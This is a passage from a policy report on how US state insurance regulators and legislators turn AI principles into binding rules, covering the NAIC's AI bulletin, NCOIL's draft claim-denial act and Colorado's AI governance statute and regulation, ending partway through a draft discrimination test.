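# How voluntary AI principles become binding law across many states: the evidence from insurance model laws

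## How US states regulate insurance, and what makes a rule binding

AI principles are statements that companies should build and use artificial intelligence fairly, openly and safely, with somebody accountable for the results. Companies, industry groups and governments have published many of them, but a company that ignores one breaks no law. A principle becomes binding only when a legislature or regulator turns it into a duty that someone can check and enforce. In the United States, much of that work falls to the fifty states, each with its own legislature.

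Every state regulates the insurers that do business there, but state regulators also have an unusually long record of writing rules together. For about 150 years, they have drafted common texts for one another to adopt. Some of these texts spread widely, some stalled, and many changed as states adopted them. In 2020 the regulators agreed on a set of AI principles, and in December 2023 they issued a shared document on how insurers should govern AI.

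### Who writes insurance rules

In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the US Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states. The Court overturned that ruling in 1944. A year later, Congress returned regulation to the states with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, based on a proposal from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, an NAIC background page on the law, calls this delegation "contingent" because Congress can still legislate on insurance if it does so expressly, and federal antitrust law applies where the states fail to regulate.

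A commissioner heads a state's insurance department. The NAIC, the commissioners' association, dates from 1871. Its governing members are the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, according to the NAIC's *Our Story*. The NAIC cannot make law. When a member of Congress pressed the association on its legal standing in 2012, its president, Kevin McCarty, replied that it offers a forum for setting standards but that "the decision to implement such standards remains with the individual states" (PropertyCasualty360, 2012).

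Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks this modest description is misleading. In *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* (2018), he called the NAIC the most powerful entity in US insurance regulation, although it is a private non-profit corporation. Many state insurance codes refer to the latest edition of an NAIC manual, so a change to the manual changes the law in those states. The two accounts can be reconciled, because legislatures gave the manual its legal force but did so in advance, for text they had not yet seen.

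State lawmakers have their own body, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL). It was founded in 1969 and draws mainly on legislators who sit on insurance and financial committees. According to NCOIL's *History & Purpose*, its aims include asserting "the prerogative of legislators" in making insurance policy. Its members vote on insurance law, whereas the commissioners who make up the NAIC enforce it. Both organizations write model laws, sometimes on the same subject. In 2006 NCOIL adopted a Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law, which covers how states examine insurers' treatment of customers (Claims Journal, 2006). The catalogue in the NAIC's *Model Laws* lists a model with the same name.

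### A test for "binding"

A rule binds a firm, in the sense used from here on, when three things are in place:

1. a stated duty, which the firm could breach;
2. an authority entitled to check whether the firm has breached it;
3. a consequence if it has.

The test adapts a scheme from the study of international agreements. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures how far an arrangement amounts to law by its obligation (whether it legally binds the parties), its precision (how clearly it defines the required conduct) and its delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. In the test used here, obligation and precision make up the duty, and delegation becomes the authority to check.

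Abbott and colleagues deliberately left enforcement by a coercive sovereign out of their definition because virtually no international institution could have met that requirement. That reason does not apply to US states, which have courts and regulators that can impose penalties, so this report adds enforcement to the definition.

The NAIC's 2020 AI principles stress fairness, accountability and transparency, among other things, and the 2023 document repeats them: "Governance should prioritize transparency, fairness, and accountability" in the design and implementation of AI systems. Taken alone, that sentence fails all three parts of the test. "Should" only recommends, and "prioritize" sets no minimum an insurer must meet. If an insurer's pricing software charged one group of drivers more than another, the sentence would not settle whether the insurer had failed to prioritize fairness. It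 also names nobody to decide that question and sets no penalty for failing.

Making a principle such as "fairness" more precise would not be enough to make it binding. State rating laws forbid property and casualty insurers from charging rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", and "unfairly discriminatory" is not much more exact than "fairness". Those laws bind because they also require insurers to file their rates with a regulator, who can refuse them where the state requires approval. Abbott and colleagues make the general point that a legal system can work with a broad standard such as "do not drive recklessly", as well as with a speed limit, if courts and agencies settle what the standard means case by case.

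### The forms a rule can take

Between a bare principle and an act of Congress lie several legal forms. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Nobody | Nobody |
| Guideline | Nobody, until a state builds a rule on it | Nobody, until then |
| Bulletin | Nobody by itself; insurers remain bound by the statutes it interprets | The commissioner, under those statutes |
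| Examination standard | Examiners, as working instructions; insurers too, where state law incorporates it | The commissioner |
| Model regulation | Insurers, once a state regulator issues it | The commissioner and the courts |
| Model law | Insurers, once a legislature enacts it | The commissioner and the courts |
| Accreditation standard | The state and its insurance department | The NAIC, by withholding accreditation |
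| Interstate compact | Member states, and insurers that file products under it | The compact's commission and state regulators |
| Federal statute | Everyone it covers, in every state | Federal agencies and the courts |

The NAIC uses "guideline" to mean a regulatory best practice that a state can turn into a law, regulation or bulletin. It reserves model laws for subjects that need a national minimum standard or uniform treatment, and it commits staff to promoting them. These labels describe the NAIC's commitment to a text and do not determine the text's effect in a particular state. For example, the NAIC now lists the Property and Casualty Model Rating Law as a guideline, but the model's ban on unfairly discriminatory rates is binding law wherever a legislature has enacted it.

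Bulletins are notices of how an insurance department intends to interpret an issue, and they "do not generally carry the force of law", according to the NAIC's Legal Division. The AI model bulletin of December 2023 is one of these. The NAIC (2023) wrote in it that insurers "are expected to" keep a written programme for the responsible use of AI, called an AIS Program, but that they may demonstrate compliance by other means. It added that the bulletin's goal is not to prescribe specific practices. An insurer therefore does not break the law merely by having no such programme.

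The bulletin still has some force because it relies on statutes that states already have. It lists those on unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance disclosure, property and casualty rates, and market conduct, with blanks where each state inserts its own citation. Those statutes impose the duties and grant the power to investigate. The bulletin adds notice that the department will apply them to AI, and a long list of records that examiners may request, from inventories of predictive models to contracts with outside vendors.

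Examination standards, the handbooks and procedures that examiners follow when they inspect an insurer, have a disputed legal status. At an NCOIL meeting in Chicago, Maine's insurance superintendent, Eric Cioppa, argued that the NAIC material to which state laws refer is technical guidance and could not support an enforcement action. The R Street Institute's *NCOIL, NAIC on collision course over delegation authority*, an opinion piece from a think tank that wants the NAIC's role cut back, rejected that view, and Schwarcz likewise treats the incorporated manuals as law. The answer depends largely on the wording of each state's code. An insurer must follow the handbook if a statute requires it to, but if examiners merely use the handbook, the insurer has to answer their questions without being bound by the handbook itself.

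A model law needs a state legislature to pass it, whereas an insurance commissioner can issue a model regulation alone, but only under powers that a statute has already granted. For example, the NAIC's Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Model Act requires insurers to report on their governance, and a companion model regulation sets the content and form of the report. Neither has any effect in a state until that state adopts it. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, several model laws never reach a legislature, and states often amend the ones that do.

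Accreditation standards apply to states, not insurers. Accreditation is the NAIC's certification of a state insurance department, and to obtain it a state must have certain model laws or their equivalent. If a state lost accreditation, other states would no longer defer to its supervision of the insurers based there. This gives the legislature a strong reason to enact the required laws, which then bind insurers.

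An interstate compact goes further, because the states that join it share a rule-making body. Under the Insurance Compact's *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact*, each member state enacts the same statute, which creates a joint commission for life insurance, annuities, disability income and long-term care products. The commission can adopt a uniform standard by a two-thirds vote of its members. The standard has the force of law in member states, but only for products that insurers file with the commission instead of with individual states. A state may also opt out of a standard. InsuranceNewsNet's *North Dakota the 47th jurisdiction to join the interstate insurance compact* reported that South Carolina had been the first member to leave the compact, in a dispute over reviews of long-term care rates.

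An ordinary state statute can prevail even over a compact standard that some forty states share. Colorado law barred life insurers from refusing payment for suicide after a policy's first year, while a compact standard allowed a two-year exclusion. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the legislature could not delegate to the Insurance Compact's commission the power to issue a standard that contradicted the statute. The commission responded that the court had not followed the cases enforcing binding agreements between states, but acknowledged that other states have similar limits on delegation. The position of a form in the table is therefore only a rough guide.

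### Uniformity, arbitrage and preemption

Uniformity is the degree to which states' rules on a subject are the same in text and in application. Two states can each have an "AI law" with very little uniformity between them. Even a shared text may not be applied uniformly. The AI model bulletin, for example, includes a drafting note that individual states may already define its terms differently. The NAIC describes the ability to tailor law to a state's own residents as the value of state-based regulation, and it seeks common rules only in some areas.

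Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a weaker jurisdiction's rules apply to it. In insurance, the worry is often about domicile, the state where an insurer is legally based and which leads the supervision of its solvency. If the home state's rules followed an insurer everywhere, the insurer could choose its regulator by choosing where to be based. The Consumer Federation of America (2003) criticized an NCOIL proposal on market conduct partly for this reason, objecting that it would put in charge the state "most subject to political pressure" from the company. Differences between states' rules allow arbitrage only if an insurer can choose the weaker rules and still sell in the stricter state.

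Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It can make the law uniform across states at once, but it can also remove state protections without replacing them. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, as printed in the United States Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), limits preemption of state insurance law. Under the Act, courts may not read an act of Congress to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law regulating insurance unless the act "specifically relates to the business of insurance". State AI laws outside insurance do not have this protection.

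### How far insurance resembles AI

Large insurers and large AI developers both operate nationally, while their rules come from many legislatures. Both subjects are technical enough that most legislators depend on outside help to draft a bill, and Congress could step in on either. That possibility has long shaped how the insurance bodies act. In 2004 the NAIC and NCOIL were under pressure to show Congress a united front, with an estimated $12 billion a year in state premium taxes at stake (Insurance Journal 2004). The insurance record is also large enough to study systematically. *The market for model laws* (Alexander, Grace and Luo 2025) traced how 197 NAIC model laws spread among the states.

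However, regulating AI differs from regulating insurance in two important ways. Insurers need a certificate of authority to sell in a state, so the AI model bulletin is addressed to companies that hold one. No state licenses the training of AI models in this way, so a regulator cannot rely on a licence to get records from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Every state also has an insurance department with examiners and a body of statutes, and a bulletin on AI could draw on those statutes at once. A legislature regulating AI in general may have to create the duty, choose an agency to enforce it and pay for the expertise in a single bill.

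Insurance regulators also have more capacity to draft shared rules. The NAIC has 576 employees and a 2026 budget of $178.8 million, according to InvestmentNews. State AI regulators have no association of comparable age or size to write a common text, update it and send people to argue for it in state capitals.

A shared text that succeeded in insurance may have done so because of the licence, the department or the NAIC's staff, and a similar AI text might not do as well without them. A text that stalled despite these advantages is a considerably stronger reason to expect trouble with AI laws.

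## Choosing the legal form: bulletin, regulation or statute

Anyone who wants an AI rule for insurers must decide early whose agreement to seek. A commissioner can issue a bulletin alone, and can also issue a regulation alone if a statute grants the power. A new statute needs the votes of legislators in every state that adopts it. The forms that bind insurers most firmly therefore usually take the longest to obtain.

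States can issue a bulletin, the lightest of the three forms, quickly. The NAIC's members adopted the AI model bulletin on December 4, 2023, and Alaska issued its own version 59 days later, without a vote in its legislature. A department can also rewrite a bulletin when it needs to, which helps with a technology that changes within months. But a bulletin has less legal force than a regulation or statute. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner, reminded colleagues that the text was "an interpretive bulletin", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*.

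Colorado chose a regulation. In 2021, its legislature gave the insurance commissioner authority over insurers' use of AI, and a regulation took effect in November 2023. The regulation requires life insurers that use external consumer data to set up a framework for governance and risk management (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). Amendments took effect in October 2025. Legislators had to vote only once, and the commissioner could then write and revise the details, though the first version took about two years.

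A model law can be useful even in states where the regulator can already write rules without a new vote by the legislature. Vermont has a general statute that lets its commissioner write regulations on disclosure to customers. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, told an NAIC meeting in September 2025 that it would be easier to use that power on AI if there were a model law to refer to, according to minutes collected in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2025).

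A statute can create a duty, a power to check compliance and a penalty together, and it stays in force after the commissioner who asked for it leaves. It is also the hardest form to correct, because legislators must pass another bill to fix a wrong definition. NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2026) include an example from J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council, a trade group for insurance technology companies, who said Montana had structured a data privacy law so badly that the state lost access to clinical trials for some time.

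### The NAIC's procedure for a model law

A model law has to clear several votes inside the NAIC before any legislature sees it. The association changed its procedure for model laws and model regulations in 2007, and the NAIC describes the steps as follows:

1. A group of regulators proposes a subject. It must call for a national minimum standard or uniform treatment, and the NAIC must commit significant resources to winning adoption. A subject that fails this two-part test can still become a guideline.
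2. The group's parent committee and the NAIC's Executive Committee approve the project before drafting starts, unless federal law requires the model.
3. State regulators write the text with help from NAIC staff. They hold public meetings, take comments from industry and consumer groups, and have one year plus one national meeting to finish.
4. The parent committee adopts the draft by a two-thirds vote.
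5. The Executive Committee and the full membership, meeting together, adopt it by a two-thirds vote.
6. The NAIC encourages states to adopt the model with as few changes as possible, aiming for a majority of states within three years.

A commissioner who votes for a model in the full membership also promises to devote resources to putting it into effect at home. If all 56 members voted, a model would need 38 votes, at least 32 of them from states. That is more than the 26 states that make a majority, so every model that passes should start with enough committed commissioners to meet the three-year aim.

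The promise guarantees little, because a commissioner cannot make a legislature act. Adoption can be slow even for model regulations, which commissioners issue themselves. In 2021 the NAIC amended its model regulation on annuity disclosure to cover one type of annuity. By March 2026 only five jurisdictions had adopted the changes, according to a state implementation report from the NAIC (2026). The amendment was narrow, though, and may have mattered little to most states.

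The drafting deadline can slip too. In December 2025 the NAIC's technology committee gave the regulators revising its privacy model until the end of 2026 to finish (NAIC, *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Meeting Summary Report*, 2025). They were still working through the text section by section.

Even without delays, the procedure is slow compared with the pace of AI development. The NAIC holds only three national meetings a year, in spring, summer and fall, so drafting can take well over a year. If the NAIC had authorized an AI model law in December 2025 and the process took all the time its schedule allows, a majority of states would have adopted the law by about spring 2030.

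### How the AI model bulletin spread

Each commissioner was free to issue the AI model bulletin or ignore it. The NAIC (2026) keeps a dated list of the jurisdictions that have adopted it. The table groups the entries from the May 1, 2026 list by period.

| Period | New adoptions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 7 | 7 |
| April–June 2024 | 6 | 13 |
| July–September 2024 | 4 | 17 |
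| October–December 2024 | 4 | 21 |
| January–March 2025 | 3 | 24 |
| April–September 2025 | 0 | 24 |
| October–December 2025 | 1 | 25 |
| January–April 2026 | 0 | 25 |

The 25 adopters are 24 states and the District of Columbia. More than half acted in the first six months of 2024. After Wisconsin's adoption in March 2025, only Hawaii joined, in December. A North Dakota regulator said in September 2025 that the state was working on its own version, but North Dakota was not on the May 2026 list. In August 2026, *NAIC summer 2026* (Ross, 2026) still reported that "at least half" of the states had adopted, which fits the May list if the District counts as a state.

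Four more states on the list have their own instruments. Texas issued a bulletin in 2020 and California in 2022, before the NAIC's text existed. Colorado's regulation took effect three weeks before the NAIC adopted the bulletin. Of the four, only New York issued its document afterwards, as a circular letter in July 2024. California may go further. In November 2026 its insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The remaining 22 states have neither the NAIC's bulletin nor a listed alternative.

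The fast start is unsurprising because a bulletin needs only one official's decision. Commissioners who agreed with it could act within weeks. After that, little pushed the others to follow. The NAIC made supporting the bulletin's adoption one of its working group's tasks for 2026, but no more states had joined by the end of April.

A commissioner who never issues the bulletin keeps the same powers over insurers, and some departments make little use of bulletins, so the plateau should not be read as opposition to overseeing AI. Wieske told NCOIL that a number of states "don't do bulletins consistently". Of the twelve members who took part in the December 2025 meeting of the NAIC's technology committee, seven came from states with neither the bulletin nor a listed alternative, including the chair, from Florida, and the co-vice chair, from Missouri. Those states evidently see some value in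 the NAIC's work on AI, but not enough in the bulletin to issue it.

The count is also weak evidence of uniformity. The NAIC notes that its map does not judge whether a state's action contains every element of the model. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that an NAIC representative said in 2026 that about half the states had adopted the bulletin "in full or in part". Even on this generous count, the bulletin was two states short of a majority after 29 months. The NAIC aims for a model law to reach a majority within three years, which is seven months longer, but a model law needs far more agreement.

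### The 2025 dispute over an AI model law

In 2025 the NAIC considered whether AI needed a model law after all. On May 12 its Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which consists of state regulators, issued a request for information, which the law firm Mayer Brown summarized in *Big Data And Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). The group asked whether existing laws were sufficient and how people would react to a model law built on governance, transparency and accountability. It also asked whether such a law should cover every line of insurance and apply to outside vendors, and how much an insurer's size should matter.

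The working group received 33 comment letters and heard from some of the respondents in August. Supporters wanted the same rules across states and a minimum level of protection. Consumer representatives asked for consumer protection as a fourth pillar. Opponents said that regulators should identify a problem before legislating for it, and that a statute would quickly become outdated. Several respondents also said the group should instead spend its limited time on a set of questions for examining insurers' AI, then called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed AIRES.

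On September 29 the regulators disagreed over whether to write a model law or regulation. Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, argued for one, warning that other state and federal bodies would otherwise move into the field. Doug Ommen of Iowa thought it was too early because regulators would first learn what insurers were doing from the bulletin and the examination tool. He added that he did not mean legal action was unnecessary. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, replied that the argument for waiting was "one that could be made on any work on AI indefinitely" (quoted in Hilton).

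Ommen strengthened his case for waiting by naming the missing information and a way to get it. Kochenburger's objection still applies, because the NAIC set no end to the wait. On November 19 Kochenburger asked what had become of the model law. The working group's chair, Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania, replied that no decision had been made and that he wanted to poll members on disclosure and transparency. In December the technology committee heard that the working group would test the tool, revise it and then perhaps "revisit its discussion on next steps", according to the NAIC minutes. The group's 2026 task list did not include drafting a model law.

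Building the tool first was also much easier. A model law would have needed the Executive Committee's approval and two votes with two-thirds majorities, and the NAIC's members disagreed publicly. Any willing department could use the tool under its existing examination powers. Humphreys told insurers that the NAIC could not require any state to take part. Twelve states joined a trial that began in March 2026, and the working group planned to have a revised version ready for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting, according to Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026).

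Insurers' trade associations preferred this course to a model law but had reservations. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said industry representatives agreed that no model law was needed and wanted to work with the NAIC on guidance. Eight associations then asked for more detail about the trial before it started. The life insurers' association wanted participation to be voluntary and free of penalties.

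Conway was still making his case in August 2026, now with an example from his own state. Colorado had passed a broad AI law that year that gave its attorney general wide authority but left out insurance, because the 2021 statute had already put insurers' AI under the commissioner. Conway told Ross that insurers, who had at first resisted the 2021 statute, were "exceptionally happy" to have it once the alternative was a second regulator. This is good evidence that a sector with its own binding rules can be exempted from general ones, but weaker evidence for Conway's warning to the other states, because Colorado had both a statute and a regulation to point to. A state with only a bulletin would have to argue that guidance without legal force should earn the same exemption.

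### NCOIL's rival act

Meanwhile, legislators had begun working on their own statute. In July 2025 a committee of NCOIL took up a draft by Assemblyman Erik Dilan of New York and Representative Forrest Bennett of Oklahoma, based on two Florida bills that had failed that year. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only claim denials, in every line of insurance. Only a "qualified human professional", defined as someone authorized under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny claims, may deny all or part of a claim. AI may not be the sole basis for the decision.

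Before denying anything, this person must analyse the facts and the policy independently of any algorithm and check the accuracy of the algorithm's output. The insurer must record who made the decision, when and on what grounds. Its denial letter must give the customer a contact for further information and state that AI was not the sole basis for the denial. The commissioner may examine insurers for compliance and must write rules to carry out the act.

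This duty is far more definite than anything in the NAIC's bulletin, and the draft names an authority to check compliance. But it sets no penalty, so any consequence for a breach would have to come from each state's existing insurance code.

Four national trade associations, for life, health, mutual and property insurers, objected to the draft in a joint letter. They argued that different lines of insurance use AI in different ways, that existing laws apply whatever technology an insurer uses, and that NCOIL should first find out whether those laws failed to cover any specific risk. The American Medical Association supported the draft, citing health insurers that had used AI to deny coverage with little or no human oversight. A representative of America's Health Insurance Plans later denied that health insurers use AI to refuse advance approval of treatment when clinical questions are involved.

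Wieske made the most detailed criticism, at NCOIL's meeting in Atlanta on November 14, 2025. The draft defines an algorithm so broadly that it includes simple automatic checks. A person would have to review a claim that duplicated one already paid, or one that exceeded the policy's limit, which would add costs and do little for the customer. Wieske noted that software already processes more than 90% of claims at many health insurers. That figure overstates the burden, because the draft would not affect automatic approvals, but the examples of pointless reviews are still valid. Wieske also doubted that a reviewer would do more than accept the software's answer. The draft's record-keeping rules partly address this concern, because the records would show who signed a denial and the stated reasons, though not how carefully that person had reviewed the claim.

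The InsurTech Council proposed a different statute that would turn the NAIC's bulletin into law. Insurers would have to govern and test their AI in all their operations, tell customers in general terms where they use it, and let insurance departments check. Wieske said the statute would reach states that rarely issue bulletins and give regulators some ability to enforce the bulletin's expectations. Dilan welcomed the proposal and suggested the committee might combine the two texts.

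Matt Overturf, of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, wanted neither. He said that anything illegal for a person to do is also illegal for an AI system, and that nobody had yet found a gap in the law for property and casualty insurers. Representative Matt Lehman of Indiana described an insurance agent who was stopped halfway through a quote for a home. The underwriter told the agent only that "AI and other factors" had ruled the home out. Overturf replied that a person following the same guidelines would have reached the same decision.

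That may be right, but it does not address Lehman's complaint about the missing explanation. A ban on unfair outcomes is of little help to customers who cannot tell that AI was involved. When Senator George Lang of Ohio asked whether insurers tell customers that AI made a decision, Overturf did not know of any current disclosure. Kochenburger had told the NAIC in September that customers have almost no right to learn how AI affects them, except under a 1970s federal credit reporting law that covers a limited range of data.

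Disclosure is therefore the clearest gap identified in the debate, and a bulletin cannot fill it because it cannot give customers a new right. A regulation could create one in a state such as Vermont, and a statute could anywhere. The NCOIL draft would have filled only part of the gap. Its notice applies to denied claims, so the agent in Lehman's story would have learned nothing more.

NCOIL's committee did not vote on either text in Atlanta. On April 19, 2026, it adopted another measure from Dilan, the *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), which defends states' authority against federal attempts to restrict their AI laws. The resolution encourages states to protect consumers through steps that "may include the enactment of legislation" and recommends that they regulate insurers' AI "in a principles-based manner". It does not mention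 human review of denied claims.

NCOIL did not adopt the AI act at that spring meeting, although it did adopt a model act on life insurers' use of genetic information (NCOIL, 2026, April newsletter). The AI act was also not among the models under discussion in July, when the same committee heard presentations on insurers' AI and on a federal executive order (NCOIL, 2026, summer newsletter).

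## Turning a principle into a duty that can be tested

Whichever legal form regulators choose, an examiner has to know what would count as a breach. That is hard to define for fairness, which has two meanings in insurance.

State rating laws define unfair discrimination in actuarial terms. Under NAIC models, discrimination is unfair when "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", a definition that the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, cited in a letter reproduced in the NAIC's *Comments Artificial Intelligence (AI) Principles* (2020). An insurer that charges all customers in line with their expected claims is fair in this sense, even if one racial group pays more on average.

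Consumer advocates worry more about proxy discrimination, treating a protected group worse by using a factor that stands in for group membership. In a segregated city, a ZIP code may predict car theft and also indicate a customer's likely race. A price based on ZIP code could then be fair to an actuary and still discriminate by proxy. Everyone who has drafted an AI rule for insurers since 2019 has had to choose either the actuarial or the proxy meaning of discrimination, combine the two, or leave the question open.

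### The 2020 principles

The NAIC's working group on AI began with principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, issued in 2019, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC officially adopts artificial intelligence principles* (2020). The OECD included fairness, non-discrimination and equality among the values that people who build or run AI should respect, but it did not set out how to measure them.

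In December 2019 the NAIC had a draft that put these values into insurance terms. Under the draft, companies should respect laws on subjects including "discrimination" and "promotion of fair access to insurance", and AI systems should bring people benefits "greater than the cultural, social, and legal costs". An examiner could not have applied the clause on benefits, because the draft gave no way to measure a cultural cost or weigh it against a benefit. The draft did not mention proxy discrimination.

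The working group added the term "proxy discrimination" on June 30, 2020, when it approved a text that called on companies to take proactive steps to avoid such discrimination against protected classes. Fifteen members voted in favour and one abstained, according to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC's Artificial Intelligence Working Group Adopts Principles for AI* (2020).

Two insurers' associations then tried to narrow the wording. America's Health Insurance Plans wanted the text to cover only "unlawful" proxy discrimination. It argued that people disagree about what is fair, and that insurers cannot practically remove every variable slightly correlated with a protected class. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected that nobody had defined proxy discrimination, and asked for a sentence saying that the principles were not meant to expand current law.

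The Center for Economic Justice answered that the phrase was "crystal clear". It pointed out that federal law had dealt for more than 40 years with disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. That history refutes the claim that the idea was new, but it leaves open how strong a correlation, or how large a disadvantage, an insurer would have to avoid. Still, the health insurers' amendment would have made the clause redundant, since insurers must avoid unlawful discrimination anyway.

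The full NAIC unanimously adopted the principles in August 2020 and kept the term "proxy discrimination" without adding "unlawful" before it. The principles' five headings are fair and ethical; accountable; compliant; transparent; and secure, safe and robust. They contain the NAIC's most demanding language on fairness, but they are not binding. Simpson Thacher's *NAIC Adopts Guiding Principles On Insurers' Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes a description of them as "aspirational guideposts".

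### What the AI model bulletin kept and dropped

When the NAIC wrote the AI model bulletin three years later, it recommended the 2020 principles to insurers as guidance. It also expected insurers to have procedures for notifying affected customers that AI is in use. But after lobbying over how the bulletin should treat bias, the principles' phrase "proxy discrimination" was left out.

The bulletin instead uses a new term, "Adverse Consumer Outcome". This is a decision that is subject to standards the insurance department already enforces and that "adversely impacts the consumer in a manner that violates those standards". An insurer should design its AIS Program to reduce the risk of such outcomes.

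The definition of an Adverse Consumer Outcome is circular because it covers only harm that already violates an existing standard. Suppose a car insurer's model uses a factor that predicts claims and also tracks race, in a state whose rating law requires only that prices reflect expected cost. The resulting prices break no existing standard, so they are not an Adverse Consumer Outcome, however large the gap between racial groups. The insurer could document the model perfectly without changing the prices. Under the bulletin, insurers should also match their controls to the "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers", but that harm is measured only by the economic effect of an Adverse Consumer Outcome, so it excludes lawful disadvantages too.

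The bulletin adds procedures for insurers to follow. An AIS Program should make senior managers responsible for AI and accountable to the board or one of its committees. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, document how it developed them, and check for drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change. It should investigate vendors before relying on their data or models. Where appropriate, its contracts should provide for audits and require vendors to cooperate with regulators.

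Validation is also on the list, but it mainly concerns accuracy. The bulletin's examples are comparing a model's performance on new data with its earlier performance, and measuring it against expert review. A model can pass both checks and still put one group at a disadvantage. The department only "encourages" insurers to develop and use suitable methods of testing for unfair discrimination. The bulletin includes "bias analysis and minimization" among the data practices an insurer should address, but it does not define bias or specify how much is unacceptable.

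The NAIC could not have imposed a new fairness standard through a bulletin, but the process requirements can help enforce existing standards. An examiner who suspects that a model treats similar customers differently will find it easier to investigate if the insurer has a list of its models and a record of the data behind each one. However, better records will not change outcomes that existing law permits.

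### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

Colorado's legislature did set a new standard. It passed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* in June 2021, by 41 votes to 23 in the House, and the governor signed it on July 6. The statute forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. Under its definition, an insurer's use of outside data, or of a model built on such data, is unfair discrimination if three conditions hold:

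1. the data or model has a correlation with one of these characteristics;
2. using it leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group;
3. that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

This combines the two meanings of fairness. Neither correlation with race nor a higher average price is enough for a breach. Suppose a score raises one group's premiums by 12% on average, while the group's expected claims are 8% higher. Risk would account for most of the increase, and the dispute would be about the rest. The word "reasonable" leaves the regulator to decide how closely prices must follow losses.

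The statute mainly targets "external consumer data and information sources", which insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and at what price. Examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, home ownership, education and court records. Life insurers do not have to test medical or family history that bears directly on a person's risk of death, unless they feed it into a model that also uses external data. Title insurance and most commercial policies are exempt.

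Legislators also protected insurers from some consequences of testing. The statute does not require insurers to ask customers their race. The commissioner must treat the documents insurers hand over as trade secrets, and plaintiffs cannot use the department's copies in private lawsuits. Insurers must get a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model. These terms may make insurers more willing to look for problems, but they leave customers relying on the commissioner to act on what the documents reveal.

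### What insurers in Colorado must do now

In putting the statute into effect, the commissioner's department has taken one line of insurance at a time, starting with life, according to the actuarial firm Milliman. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) contains the governance duties. Many resemble the contents of an AIS Program, but the verb is "must". An insurer that uses external data must:

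- have its board, or a board committee, oversee the framework;
- form a governance group from departments such as legal, underwriting and data science;
- keep an up-to-date inventory of its data sources and models, with version control, and explain material changes;
- document how it selects vendors, while remaining responsible for meeting the rules itself;
- give customers enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision;
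- review the whole framework every year.

Each year the insurer sends the Division a report of no more than ten pages, including the title and qualifications of the person responsible for each requirement. An officer must sign it and attest that the insurer complies. An insurer that cannot attest must submit a corrective action plan. An insurer that uses no external data must file a signed statement to that effect. Breaches can lead to civil penalties, orders to stop, or the suspension or loss of a licence.

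These governance duties meet all three parts of the test for a binding rule. An examiner can check whether an inventory exists or whether an officer signed a report without first deciding what fairness means.

The amendments of October 2025 extended the regulation from life insurance to private car insurance and health benefit plans. Insurers in the new lines had to file a progress report that December and their first full compliance report by July 1, 2026. The Division adapted the definition of external data to each line. For car insurers it includes telematics, the data that devices collect about how someone drives, and for health insurers it excludes a person's medical records.

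Health insurers must now also make a healthcare provider acting for them ultimately responsible for any refusal to authorize treatment that is informed by external data or a model that uses it. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025), in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, call this a "human-in-the-loop" requirement. They also note a new duty to ensure that external data is credible, relevant and appropriate for its purpose.

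The regulation is narrower than the statute on discrimination: the framework must determine whether a model might discriminate by race, while the statute also covers sex, disability, religion and other characteristics. Insurers must correct unfair discrimination if they detect it "through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". The Division drafted such requirements for life insurance in September 2023 but had not adopted them by June 2026.

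### The draft test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* sets out the test in stages.

**Inferring race.** The insurer uses a statistical method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) to estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White, based on their first name, surname and location.

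**Testing approvals.** The insurer fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the probability that the insurer approves an application, the model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × Hispanic + *b*₂ × Black + *b*₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander + controls

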